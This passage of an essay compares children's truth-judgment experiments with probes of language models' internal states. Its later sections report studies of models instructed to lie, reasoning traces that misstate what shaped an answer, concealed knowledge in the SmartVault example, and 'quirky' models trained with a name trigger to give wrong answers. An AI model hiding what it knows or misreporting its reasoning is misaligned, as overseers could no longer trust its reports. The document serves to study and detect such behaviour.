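Scontras and Pearl built a mathematical model, with a different linking hypothesis, to separate the effects of grammar, expectations and the question under discussion. A listener in conversation usually wants to find out what happened, but the child already knows how many horses jumped, so Scontras and Pearl suppose that she decides whether she would describe the scene that way herself. In their model, her chance of accepting the sentence is the chance that a sensible speaker would say it rather than nothing.

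The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act family, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. Let *w* be the number of horses that jumped, *u* the utterance (the sentence or silence), *i* the reading and *q* the question under discussion. The three possible questions are how many horses jumped, whether all of them did, and whether none did.

The *literal listener* takes an utterance at face value and considers every outcome that fits it equally likely. On the "not all" reading, zero and one get a probability of 1/2 each. On the "none" reading, zero gets all of it, and after silence each of the three outcomes gets 1/3. This listener cares only about the answer to the question, *x*, and so adds up the outcomes that give the same answer:

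L₀(*x* | *u*, *i*, *q*) = Σ L₀(*w* | *u*, *i*), summed over every *w* that gives the answer *x* to *q*

The *speaker* knows what happened, which reading to use and what the question is, and prefers the utterance that makes the right answer more probable:

S₁(*u* | *w*, *i*, *q*) ∝ L₀(*x* | *u*, *i*, *q*)^α

The symbol ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better utterance, and Scontras and Pearl use α = 1. Suppose one horse jumped and the question is how many did. On the "not all" reading, the sentence gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, and silence gives it 1/3. The speaker therefore uses the sentence with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

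The *pragmatic listener* hears only the utterance, and works back to the outcome, the reading and the question with Bayes' rule:

L₁(*w*, *i*, *q* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*, *i*, *q*) · P(*w*) · P(*i*) · P(*q*)

Here P(*w*) stands for expectations about the horses, P(*i*) for how easily each reading comes to mind, and P(*q*) for how likely each question is.

The *final speaker* is the child. She knows only the outcome, and chooses between the sentence and silence according to how likely each is to lead the pragmatic listener to that outcome:

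S₂(*u* | *w*) ∝ Σ L₁(*w*, *i*, *q* | *u*), summed over all readings and questions

### Working out the two-horse case

Suppose that both readings are equally accessible and all three questions equally likely. When one horse has jumped, the speaker in the middle of the model uses the sentence with these probabilities:

| Question | "Not all" reading | "None" reading |
|---|---|---|
| How many horses jumped? | 0.60 | 0 |
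| Did all of them jump? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Did none of them jump? | 0.43 | 0 |

The average is 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.65 when no horse has jumped and 0.07 when both have.

If each horse has a 50% chance of success, the three outcomes have prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The pragmatic listener who hears the sentence multiplies these by 0.65, 0.37 and 0.07, and gives "one horse jumped" a final probability of 0.507. After silence, the multipliers are 0.35, 0.63 and 0.93, and the final probability is 0.496. The child's chance of accepting the sentence is 0.507/(0.507 + 0.496), or about 0.51.

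The chance of acceptance falls to 0.29 if each horse's expected success rate is 0.1 and rises to 0.80 if it is 0.9, which matches the published figures. A listener who expects both horses to succeed will assume that they did unless told otherwise, so the sentence is useful. A listener who expects them to fail will take the sentence to mean that neither jumped, so saying nothing would be less misleading.

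Raising access to the "not all" reading from 0.1 to 0.9, with even expectations, raises acceptance only from 0.42 to 0.57. Making one question much more likely than the others gives acceptance of 0.38 for "Did none jump?", 0.48 for "How many jumped?" and 0.63 for "Did all jump?" A child with an adult grammar could therefore reject the sentence most of the time just because she expects horses to be bad at jumping. Scontras and Pearl suggest that children still have to learn how to imagine a context in which an odd sentence would be useful.

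The best evidence for this comes from adults. In an earlier study by Musolino and Lidz, one of two horses jumped and adults heard, "Two horses didn't jump over the fence." This can mean that two horses failed to jump, which is false, or that it isn't the case that two horses jumped, which is true. The adults accepted the sentence 27.5% of the time. When it began "Two horses jumped over the rock, but", they accepted it 92.5% of the time. Adults know English, so the lower rate doesn't show a lack of knowledge of the language.

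### How much the model leaves to grammar

However, the model probably understates the role of grammar. In the table above, when the question is whether all of the horses jumped, the speaker uses the sentence 60% of the time on the "none" reading, even though that reading is false because one horse jumped. The model allows this because "none of them" still leads the listener to the right answer, that not all of them jumped.

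Even if a child has no access to the "not all" reading, the formulas predict that she will accept the sentence 40% of the time with even expectations and 85% of the time if she expects horses to succeed. They give the same rates for "None of the horses jumped over the fence," which has no other reading and is plainly false. It is hard to believe that children or adults would accept that sentence.

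One way to repair the model is to let the speaker use only readings on which the sentence is true. That changes the results considerably:

| What changes | Acceptance, as published | Acceptance, true readings only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.22 to 0.86 |
| Access to "not all", from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.59 |

Expectations still matter more, but access to the second reading now matters a lot. Scontras and Pearl present their model as one workable explanation and expect that others could also fit the data, which seems right.

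Even in the published version, an experimenter can't infer the cause of an acceptance rate from the rate alone. Suppose two children both expect horses to fail. One finds both readings equally accessible but thinks the question is probably whether none of the horses jumped, and she accepts the sentence 18% of the time. The other has no particular question in mind but can hardly access the "not all" reading, and accepts the sentence 17% of the time. The experimenter would need to change the story to tell them apart.

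The rate also doesn't measure how often people understand the sentence to mean "not all". *Plausibility guides interpretation* (2026) adapts the model to listeners who don't know what happened. In one of its examples, a radio or television caller complained that all of Disney's animation work had moved to California, and Michael Eisner, who ran Disney, replied that "everything has not moved to California." A listener who knows that some of it has moved can rule out "nothing has moved" and conclude that he meant "not all". A child who watched the horses already knows the outcome. High expectations make her more willing to accept the sentence because it corrects them. The same expectation affects understanding and acceptance in different ways, so an experimenter who wants to know what a sentence means to a child should be careful about treating the two as the same measurement.

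### What the question asks for

The linking hypothesis also depends on the wording of the question. *The importance of being earnest*, a study in *Glossa Psycholinguistics*, tested this with a dice game. Anna rolls first, and Sue announces the result of the game before Kate has rolled. Depending on Anna's roll, the chance that Sue is right is 0%, 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% or 100%. Participants then learned Kate's roll and answered one of six questions about Sue or her statement. The analysis covers 1,069 people.

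When people were asked whether the statement was true, whether it was correct or whether Sue was right, their answers depended only on the outcome. They counted a guess as right if it turned out to be true, even if Sue had had little reason to make it. Their judgments of whether the statement was "natural" also depended on her evidence, and they mostly called it "justified" only if she had been certain and turned out to be right. This supports asking children whether the puppet is right. But the study varied only the speaker's evidence, so judgments of "right" may still depend on other things, such as the question under discussion. Researchers who ask a language model whether a statement is "reasonable" or "justified" shouldn't assume that they are measuring what the model takes to be true.

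The number of possible answers also affects the results. Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, showed 200 adults cards with animals on them. A blindfolded character guessed what was on each card. If he said "There is a cat or a dog" and the card had both, his guess was literally true, but people often take "or" to mean "not both". When participants could answer only "wrong" or "right", they called the guess wrong 38% of the time. With five options, including "kinda right", they called it wrong 6% of the time but chose an answer short of "right" 63% of the time.

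So the share of people who noticed the problem with "or" could be 6%, 38% or 63%, depending on which options they were given and how the researcher counts the intermediate ones. These choices can also change which sentence people object to more. Bob sometimes said "There is a cat" when the card had a cat and a dog. With two options, people objected to this much less often than to "or" (14% against 38%). With five options, they objected to it more often (76% against 63%), if anything short of "right" counts as an objection. Jasbi and colleagues propose that people call a sentence "right" when a speaker would be likely enough to say it, and that how likely is enough depends on the options available.

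### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The linking hypothesis behind a probe is that a model knows whatever a simple classifier can read from its internal states. But latent knowledge also has to be usable, and a probe tests only whether the information is present.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes two ways this link can fail. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, a problem that better test items can address. It may also detect the right property even though later layers never use it, and no choice of test items can rule that out.

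*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the model's state that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them flipped the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. A probe can therefore find information the model doesn't use and miss information it does use.

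The natural check is to interfere with the information and see what happens. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction a probe reads and removed it. If **h** is the model's internal state and **v** is the probe's direction, with a length of 1, the new state is

**h**′ = **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**

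For example, if **h** is (2, 1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then **v** · **h** is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6). The probe now reads zero, and the part of the state at right angles to **v** stays the same. If the model then does worse at a task, it was probably using what the researcher removed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did something similar with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give false answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though chance would give two or three. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about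 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones.

The 27% comes from the most favorable set of features. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% and 8.5%. The shared features were also bound to do well, since Tiwari and colleagues had selected them for their influence on the answer. The probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones but changed fewer answers, so a large change in a probe's output is a poor guide to whether the model will behave differently. The shared features may not represent truth either. In one test, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so they may just push the model towards the word "True".

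### An answer inside that doesn't come out

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short descriptions that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes/no questions about cause and effect. On 80 questions, a probe recovered the answer that fits the description at least 97% of the time in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

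To find out whether the models used this information, Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

- They removed the main direction that separates pairs of questions with opposite answers. The difference between the model's predictions for the two questions shrank by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.
- They moved the state along that direction without changing anything else. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.
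- They replaced the whole state with one from a similar question that agrees with common sense. This corrected 57% of the 42 answers the model had gotten wrong.

The 96% that Ding and Zhang take as evidence that the model uses the direction may only reflect how they defined the direction. It is the main difference between the paired states, and removing that difference late in the model should make the outputs similar whatever it represents. A separate method that erases everything a linear probe could read about the label reduced the difference in outputs by only 22%. Replacing the whole state is also inconclusive, because the new state comes from another question and may carry that question's answer.

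Changing the question format gives better evidence. When the model had to choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" as options A and B, it scored 99%, compared with 26% on the yes/no question. A model that couldn't use the information could not choose the right option so reliably. The three-year-olds in Okanda and Itakura's study also did better with two options than with yes/no questions. Ding and Zhang warn, however, that their original probe was partly tied to the question's format, and that a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% on others.

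### Interventions that fail

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's internal information to improve its medical answers. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B a set of 400 descriptions and messages about patients, 144 of which described something dangerous. The model recognized 65 of the dangerous cases (45%), while a probe on its internal states had an AUC of 0.98.

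These two numbers aren't comparable, because the 45% depends on the model's cut-off for calling a case dangerous and an AUC doesn't. The model was also right about 84% of the harmless cases. Together, the two rates give a d' of about 0.9, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, and show that the model leaned towards calling cases harmless. The way the researchers assembled the cases may also have helped the probe. A doctor wrote half of them, and 132 of those 200 were dangerous, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that recognized only which cases the doctor had written would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe probably still does better than the model's answers, but by less than it first appears.

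Basu and colleagues then pushed the model's states towards those of dangerous cases it had recognized. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed, but made it get 4 of the 65 correct ones wrong. At a lower strength it corrected 5, while a random direction corrected 7. They conclude that current methods can't reliably turn internal knowledge into correct answers. That is a fair practical conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model never uses the information. Their direction was only moderately similar to the one that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and an intervention can fail because it is too weak, too crude or in the wrong layer. Crain and Thornton made the same argument about children's failures.

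Other results are just as mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Llama models that separated true from false across many kinds of statement. Pushing an 8-billion-parameter model along it slightly lowered the odds of correct answers over wrong ones on factual questions, to about 0.93 times their original value. Directions that worked for only one kind of statement slightly raised the odds, to about 1.05 times their original value on average. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, relations between broader and narrower concepts were often fairly easy to decode but had little influence on the words the model predicted.

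### Looking for use in the right place

If researchers count information as knowledge only when it affects the answer, they could dismiss the concealed knowledge they are looking for.

In the SmartVault example, a researcher who erases the predictor's information about the theft should check whether the video predictions get worse, as well as whether the answer changes. The predictor needs the information to predict the video, but a human simulator might give the same answer without it, and a researcher who checked only the answer would conclude that nothing uses the information.

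Deception could also provide evidence of knowledge. In Jayabahu's game, the model can't reliably deceive a rival without using the true value. If a researcher removed that value from the model's states, its answers to rivals should become right about half the time, because it would still try to deceive them but would no longer know which answer was false. The researcher would have to remove the value before the layer where the model works out its reply, since after that point the model could lie without it.

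## When neither true nor false is the right answer

The puppet task lets a child answer only "right" or "wrong". That is enough when a sentence is plainly true or false and the child knows which. But if the mouse picked up all of the carrots, "The mouse picked up some of the carrots" is true, and an adult would still want to correct it. A sentence about the current king of France may be neither true nor false. And a child who missed the end of a story may not know what happened. In all of these cases the child has to say "right" or "wrong", and the researcher can't tell afterwards what the child meant.

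### The middle strawberry

Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, tested the carrot sentence with a cartoon character called Mr. Caveman, who wanted help with his English. Children aged five and six watched a mouse pick up all the carrots. Mr. Caveman then said that the mouse had picked up some of them, and each child told him whether that was right. Other sentences left something out without using "some". For example, a dog painted a triangle and a heart, and Mr. Caveman mentioned only the triangle.

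The 20 children made almost no mistakes on plainly true or false sentences, but they rejected the underinformative ones only 29% of the time. The 20 adults objected every time. Earlier researchers had taken similar results to mean that children under seven lack some of the skill needed to work out what a speaker implies. However, a third of the adults' objections to sentences like the one about the triangle were indirect, such as "yes, but he also painted the heart", rather than a plain "wrong".

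Katsos and Bishop then had 18 other children reward Mr. Caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry for the same sentences:

| Mr. Caveman's sentence | Huge | Big | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and complete | 92.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| True but underinformative | 3% | 87% | 10% |
| False | 2.5% | 0% | 97.5% |

Sixteen of the 18 children consistently gave the underinformative sentences the middle-sized strawberry, and the other two mostly gave the smallest. In signal detection terms, a child with two possible answers has one cut-off, and where she sets it determines whether she accepts or rejects the underinformative sentences. A third answer gives her a second cut-off. The 29% therefore probably reflects how bad a sentence had to be before a child would call it wrong, more than whether she noticed the problem.

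Children who see three strawberries may feel they ought to use all three, which could explain why they used the middle one but not why they reserved it for the underinformative sentences. A better objection is that different children took the two versions. Schaeken gave the same children both kinds of scale and also found that they chose the middle options more often for underinformative sentences.

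Katsos and Bishop caution that a child may give the middle strawberry because she noticed that Mr. Caveman could have said "all", without taking "some" to mean "not all". The problem that Jasbi and colleagues raised about intermediate answers also applies here. Children objected 10% of the time if only the smallest strawberry counts as an objection, and 97% of the time if anything below the largest counts. The 97% figure is the right one for whether children noticed that Mr. Caveman could have said "all", and the 10% figure is the right one for whether they thought he was wrong.

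### The better of two descriptions

In the felicity judgment task, the child hears two descriptions of the same scene and chooses the better one. If the mouse picked up all the carrots, one puppet might say that it picked up some of them and another that it picked up all of them. Both descriptions are true, so the child can't choose by asking which is true. Because the child has to pick one, it doesn't matter how strict the child is.

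Foppolo, Guasti and Chierchia (2012), in *Scalar Implicatures in Child Language*, report that four- and five-year-olds did very well on this task. In an ordinary truth value judgment task, five-year-olds rejected "some" used in place of "all" only 42% of the time. The rate rose to 72.5% in a version meant to make them more aware that "some" can mean either "at least some" or "some but not all".

Thornton's 2021 chapter, *Judgments of Acceptability, Truth, and Felicity in Child Language*, prefers the felicity task, concluding that researchers have used it reliably while nobody has yet shown that the three-way task works. This seems harsh given the strawberry results, but the chapter makes a good argument that explicit alternatives can reveal what a child's decision was based on. A middle strawberry shows only that something bothered her, whereas if two descriptions differ in one word, the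 researcher knows what she was comparing.

The drawback of the felicity task is that it supplies the word "all", which a child would have to think of herself to object to "some" unprompted. Foppolo and colleagues treat thinking of "all" as a separate step in working out what the speaker implied. A child who succeeds only when she hears both words may know which is better without being able to come up with it herself. Mr. Caveman never offered "all" as an alternative, so the children's choice of strawberries is better evidence of whether they can.

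### Sentences with a gap

An underinformative sentence is true, but "The circles are white" is harder to classify when some circles are white and others are black. Many linguists say the sentence is then neither true nor false, which they call a truth-value gap.

Simon-Pearson and Syrett (2018), in *Assessing Truth and Speaker Knowledge When Utterances Are Not Maximally True*, told 48 children aged three to six stories about two groups. In one, all the red dinosaurs went to a bookstore, but only some of the green ones did. A puppet then said that the red dinosaurs went to the bookstore and the green dinosaurs did too. Children rejected such sentences 52% of the time, or 58% when the puppet left out "the". When none of the second group had done so, they rejected the sentence 83% to 88% of the time.

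A rejection rate of 52% could come from children guessing or, as with the spare objects in tests of "every", from one group that consistently accepts the sentences and another that consistently rejects them. In the two-way version of Katsos and Bishop's task, 13 of the 20 children accepted nearly every "some" sentence and four rejected nearly all of them, so few were guessing.

Simon-Pearson and Syrett also asked children and adults whether the puppet knew who had gone to the bookstore. Participants could answer with a big star for "definitely", a medium one for "kinda" or a small one for "definitely not". When the puppet had been right about one group and completely wrong about the other, adults tended towards the medium star and children towards the small one. Children and adults may therefore not use a middle option in the same way, which gives Thornton some reason for caution.

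### "I don't know"

Children often answer questions without having the information they need. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Interviewing children and adults*, told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and 23 adults, then asked them questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the stories. When an unanswerable question was open, such as one beginning with "what" or "who", most children correctly said they didn't know. When it was a yes/no question, most children said yes or no, as did just over a fifth of the adults.

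The children's admissions on open questions suggest that many of them could tell when they didn't know. An older experiment that Katsos and Bishop describe also suggests this. Six-year-olds heard ambiguous instructions for finding one of three toy people, and could point to a "mystery man" if they didn't know which was meant. They pointed to him 68% of the time, yet when the experimenter asked whether the instructions had given enough information, they said yes 80% of the time.

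Children's willingness to say "don't know" also depends on who is asking. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, staged an event for 149 children and found that they were more likely to say it to an interviewer who hadn't been there. In the puppet task, a child who has lost track is probably discouraged from admitting it, both because the experimenter has just acted out the story and because the question is yes/no.

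One remedy is to tell children that they may say "I don't know". Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, found that instructions before the interview helped six-year-olds do so without reducing their correct answers. But a research summary from Palo Alto University describes a study in which such instructions reduced both right and wrong answers. We would expect this if the instructions made children demand more evidence before answering, without making them better at judging what they knew.

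Children can also guess when asked open questions. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, predicted that children would guess more when an open question asked for a color or a number. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* reports that children are particularly likely to guess at those questions.

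"I don't know" can also hide knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, a study of questionnaires about autism, discusses the concern that people choose this answer when they have partial knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B could do the same if given the option UNKNOWN. If it chose UNKNOWN every time, it would appear to know nothing, even if its scores for YES and NO still partly separated the true items from the false ones.

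### A probe with three verdicts

A two-way probe has the same problem as the child, because it must classify every sentence as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a probe called sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning) that can also classify a statement as "neither". They trained it on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them.

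Many truth probes read only the internal state at the end of a sentence. sAwMIL reads the state at every word or word-part. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false yet, so most of those states should carry no verdict. Training has three steps:

1. A classifier learns from whole sentences. It knows that a true sentence contains at least one informative word, but not which one.
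2. The researchers label a word as informative if it gets one of the highest scores and belongs to the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia". They label all other words as uninformative.
3. A new classifier learns from the individual words with these labels.

The researchers do this once for true statements against all others, once for false and once for neither. They then adjust the three scores to make them comparable and convert them into probabilities. If the adjusted scores are *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the probability of verdict *k* is

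*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + e^(*z*₃))

Conformal prediction then decides whether the probabilities justify a verdict. In its simplest form, the researcher takes labelled statements that the probe hasn't seen and finds a cut-off that the correct label usually reaches. Suppose that the correct label has a probability of at least 0.4 for 90% of these statements. For a new statement, the method keeps every label that reaches 0.4:

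| True | False | Neither | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | True |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | True, neither |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | None |

Only the first row gives a verdict. If the new statements are like the earlier ones, the labels kept will include the correct one about 90% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of statement. "Correct" here means the label that people assigned, which may not be what the model has learned.

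Withholding a verdict is different from giving a verdict of "neither". A confident "neither" is meant to be evidence about the model, while the withheld verdict in the second row reflects the probe's inability to distinguish "true" from "neither".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with three two-way probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added conformal prediction to the two-way probes and counted a statement as "neither" if the probe didn't settle on exactly one label. These probes still often confidently labeled statements about invented cities as true or false. When asked directly, the models showed a familiar response bias. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. sAwMIL did better than both the two-way probes and direct questioning, including on subjects it hadn't trained on.

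The comparison was rather unequal, though, because the two-way probes were trained without any "neither" statements. A simpler three-way classifier, trained only on the last word's state, did about as well as sAwMIL when both were tested on that state, but worse on whole sentences and on new subjects. Much of sAwMIL's advantage over two-way probes therefore seems to come from training on "neither" statements.

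Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent true and false as opposites, because the directions that sAwMIL found for them weren't opposite. But this could happen even if true and false are opposites. If the average states of true, false and neither statements were at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the direction to "true" from the average of the other two corners would be at 120 degrees to the corresponding direction for "false". The angle would be 180 degrees if "neither" were halfway between true and false. So the result is better evidence that models don't represent "neither" as the midpoint between true and false.

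It is less clear what the probe's "neither" detects. All of its "neither" statements contained made-up names, so it may have learned to recognize strange words. True statements about real but very obscure villages would help test this. If the model has never learned where a village is, the probe should output "neither" even though the name is real.

### Moving the boundary of truth

Famous fictional places are another useful test because they appear in a model's training data but aren't real. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled either the invented or the fictional statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many factually true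 statements it classified differently. The models' internal states stayed the same, so only the probe's boundary could move.

| Subject | Verdicts changed, invented statements relabelled | Verdicts changed, fictional statements relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word meanings | 40.6% | 8.2% |

(The last figure should probably be 9.0%, since the published counts are 887 changes among 9,888 verdicts.)

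For word meanings, 33% of the verdicts went from "true" to "not true". These were most of the changes, surprisingly, since the new "true" category included everything in the old one. Dies and colleagues found that the models' states for invented statements were close to those for real statements, whether true or false, while the states for fictional statements were much farther away. The boundary apparently had to turn so far to include the invented statements that it excluded many real statements that were true.

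Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. In their view, models represent Bikini Bottom as separate from fact because their training data contains a lot about it, but they have no such category for a place missing from that data. This is plausible, but the 40.6% may understate how stable the models are. For word meanings, relabelled invented statements outnumbered true ones and made up about 59% of the new "true" category. The original probe was also weak on word meanings, and had already classed 30% of the true statements as "not true", compared with 6% for cities.

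The number of statements alone can't explain the gap between invented and fictional statements. Fictional statements made up half of the "true" category for word meanings, yet they changed far fewer verdicts, hardly more than random numbers did (7.3%). The percentages measure how far a probe moves when someone changes the definition of truth it learns from, while the model itself stays the same.

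### Three meanings of "neither"

"Neither" can mean that a sentence has no truth value, that the subject doesn't know its truth value, or that the subject knows it but won't endorse the sentence. The half-right sentence about the dinosaurs has no truth value. Children lacked the knowledge to answer the questions that Waterman and colleagues' stories left open. A child who gives the middle strawberry to the sentence with "some of the carrots" probably knows that the sentence is true but won't fully endorse it.

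Sentences about invented cities such as Staakess mix the first two meanings of "neither", because the city doesn't exist and no model has learned anything about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as too little support for either a statement or its negation. This is closest to a lack of knowledge, but their items can't separate the two meanings.

A test could pair the sentence "The town clock is slow" with three different stories. The model would read one of the stories below and then judge the sentence. The last three columns are predictions.

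| Meaning of "neither" | Story | Answer in its own words | Logit margin (YES minus NO) | Three-way probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truth value | The town took down its only clock years ago. | "There is no town clock." | Probably low, as for a false sentence | Neither |
| No knowledge | The town has a clock, but the story doesn't mention what time it shows. | "The story doesn't say." | Between those for true and false sentences | Neither |
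| Refusal to endorse | The clock runs ten minutes slow, but the model has instructions not to discuss the town's property. | "I can't comment on that." | Probably high, as for a true sentence | True |

Because of response bias, the margin for the second story might not be near zero, so the researcher would have to compare it with the margins for sentences that the stories clearly make true or false. In the third story, the margin compares two words that the model is unlikely to output. It would help to also record the total probability of YES and NO, since a very low total suggests that the model is about to output something else.

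If the probe works, it should separate the refusal from the other two cases, because the model still has the information that the clock is slow. The probe can't separate a missing clock from missing information, since it labels both "neither". To tell these apart, the researcher can add the sentence "The town has a clock," which is false in the story with no clock and true in the story with missing information.

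## Follow-up questions, and subjects that may conceal what they know

When a child says that the puppet is wrong, the experimenter asks, "What really happened?" The child's reply helps show whether she rejected the puppet's sentence for the right reason, but only if she is trying to answer correctly and says what she thinks. A language model may do neither, sometimes because someone trained it not to. Models trained this way are also useful, because researchers know what the models are hiding and can check whether a method finds it.

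### "What really happened?"

Meroni and colleagues asked a follow-up question whenever a child rejected what the puppet said. Suppose the puppet says, "He said that the Troll is the best jumper." One child might reply, "No, RoboCop said it was Grover." She has taken "he" to be RoboCop, as Principle C requires. Another might reply, "No, Grover jumped higher." She may have ignored "he said" and judged only whether the Troll was the best jumper. Without the follow-up, both children would seem to know Principle C.

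The question is about the story, so the child doesn't have to explain her own thinking. The experimenter acted out the story and can check the child's reply against it.

The experimenter asks the follow-up question only after a rejection, so it can't detect a child who agrees with everything. In the rodeo experiment the right answer was yes, so the experimenter didn't follow up on any of the 43 correct answers. Asking after every answer would help, but preschoolers tend to change their guesses when somebody who knows the answer questions them.

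Children usually have little reason to deceive a puppet, though they can keep secrets. In *Children's recantation of adult wrongdoing* (2017), children between six and nine saw an experimenter break a puppet and were asked to keep it secret. The researchers studied how often children who told the truth later took it back. They knew what the children had seen because they had staged it. Linguists can't run the same kind of test on grammar, because they can't give a child knowledge of Principle C and then ask her to hide it.

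### Asking a model why

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but follow-up questions are still useful because this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20% of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise the model may go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Written reasoning may therefore be least informative for the short, simple stories that suit children.

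In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models a follow-up question whose answer the researchers already knew. They had three reasoning models make 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, which for the scientists was Einstein. The researchers added to the model's reasoning a reason for leaving that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

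| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Planted reason given, extreme | Item still listed, plausible reason | Planted reason given, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The extreme reasons are a harsh test, because a model might reject a sudden outburst about hating humans as something it would never have written. When the planted reasons were plausible, the models gave them 40% of the time on average.

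Even this figure may be too low. The researchers seem to have asked the question after every list, including lists that still contained the item. If a list includes Einstein, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" has no right answer. If DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason only when it had left the item out, it did so in about 63% of those cases. The same correction raises Qwen3-8B's figure only from 14% to about 16%, so that model does seem to be unreliable at reporting why it left an item out.

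Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal states during its other explanations partly matched a pattern linked to sycophancy. They didn't compare these states with those during honest explanations, so this is weak evidence that the model was hiding anything.

### Checking an explanation by changing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test a model's explanation by treating it as a prediction about what the model would do with a different prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. One explanation was that the function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

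The researchers also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how such changes would affect their own behavior. Neither model predicted the effects on its own behavior better than the other model did after training on the same examples. Both had apparently learned from the examples how a particular model behaves, without using any special access to their own states.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. For every model tested, the model's explanations helped a second model predict how the first would answer related questions. The study also found that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. Both studies could be right, because they used different questions and tests. But explanations that help on average can still be wrong about a particular answer, and a follow-up question to a child is meant to check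 one particular answer.

Asking the model about the story would be closer to asking "What really happened?" If the model rejects the sentence about the Troll, the researcher can ask who said what about the jumping and compare the reply with the text. This would detect a model that lost track of the characters, but not one that followed the story and answered falsely on purpose.

### Quirky models

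To evaluate a method for finding hidden knowledge, researchers need a subject that has the knowledge but doesn't report it. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such subjects by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. When an addition problem included Bob's name, for instance, the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained eight base models on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models. For every question, they knew both the correct answer and the answer they had trained the model to give.

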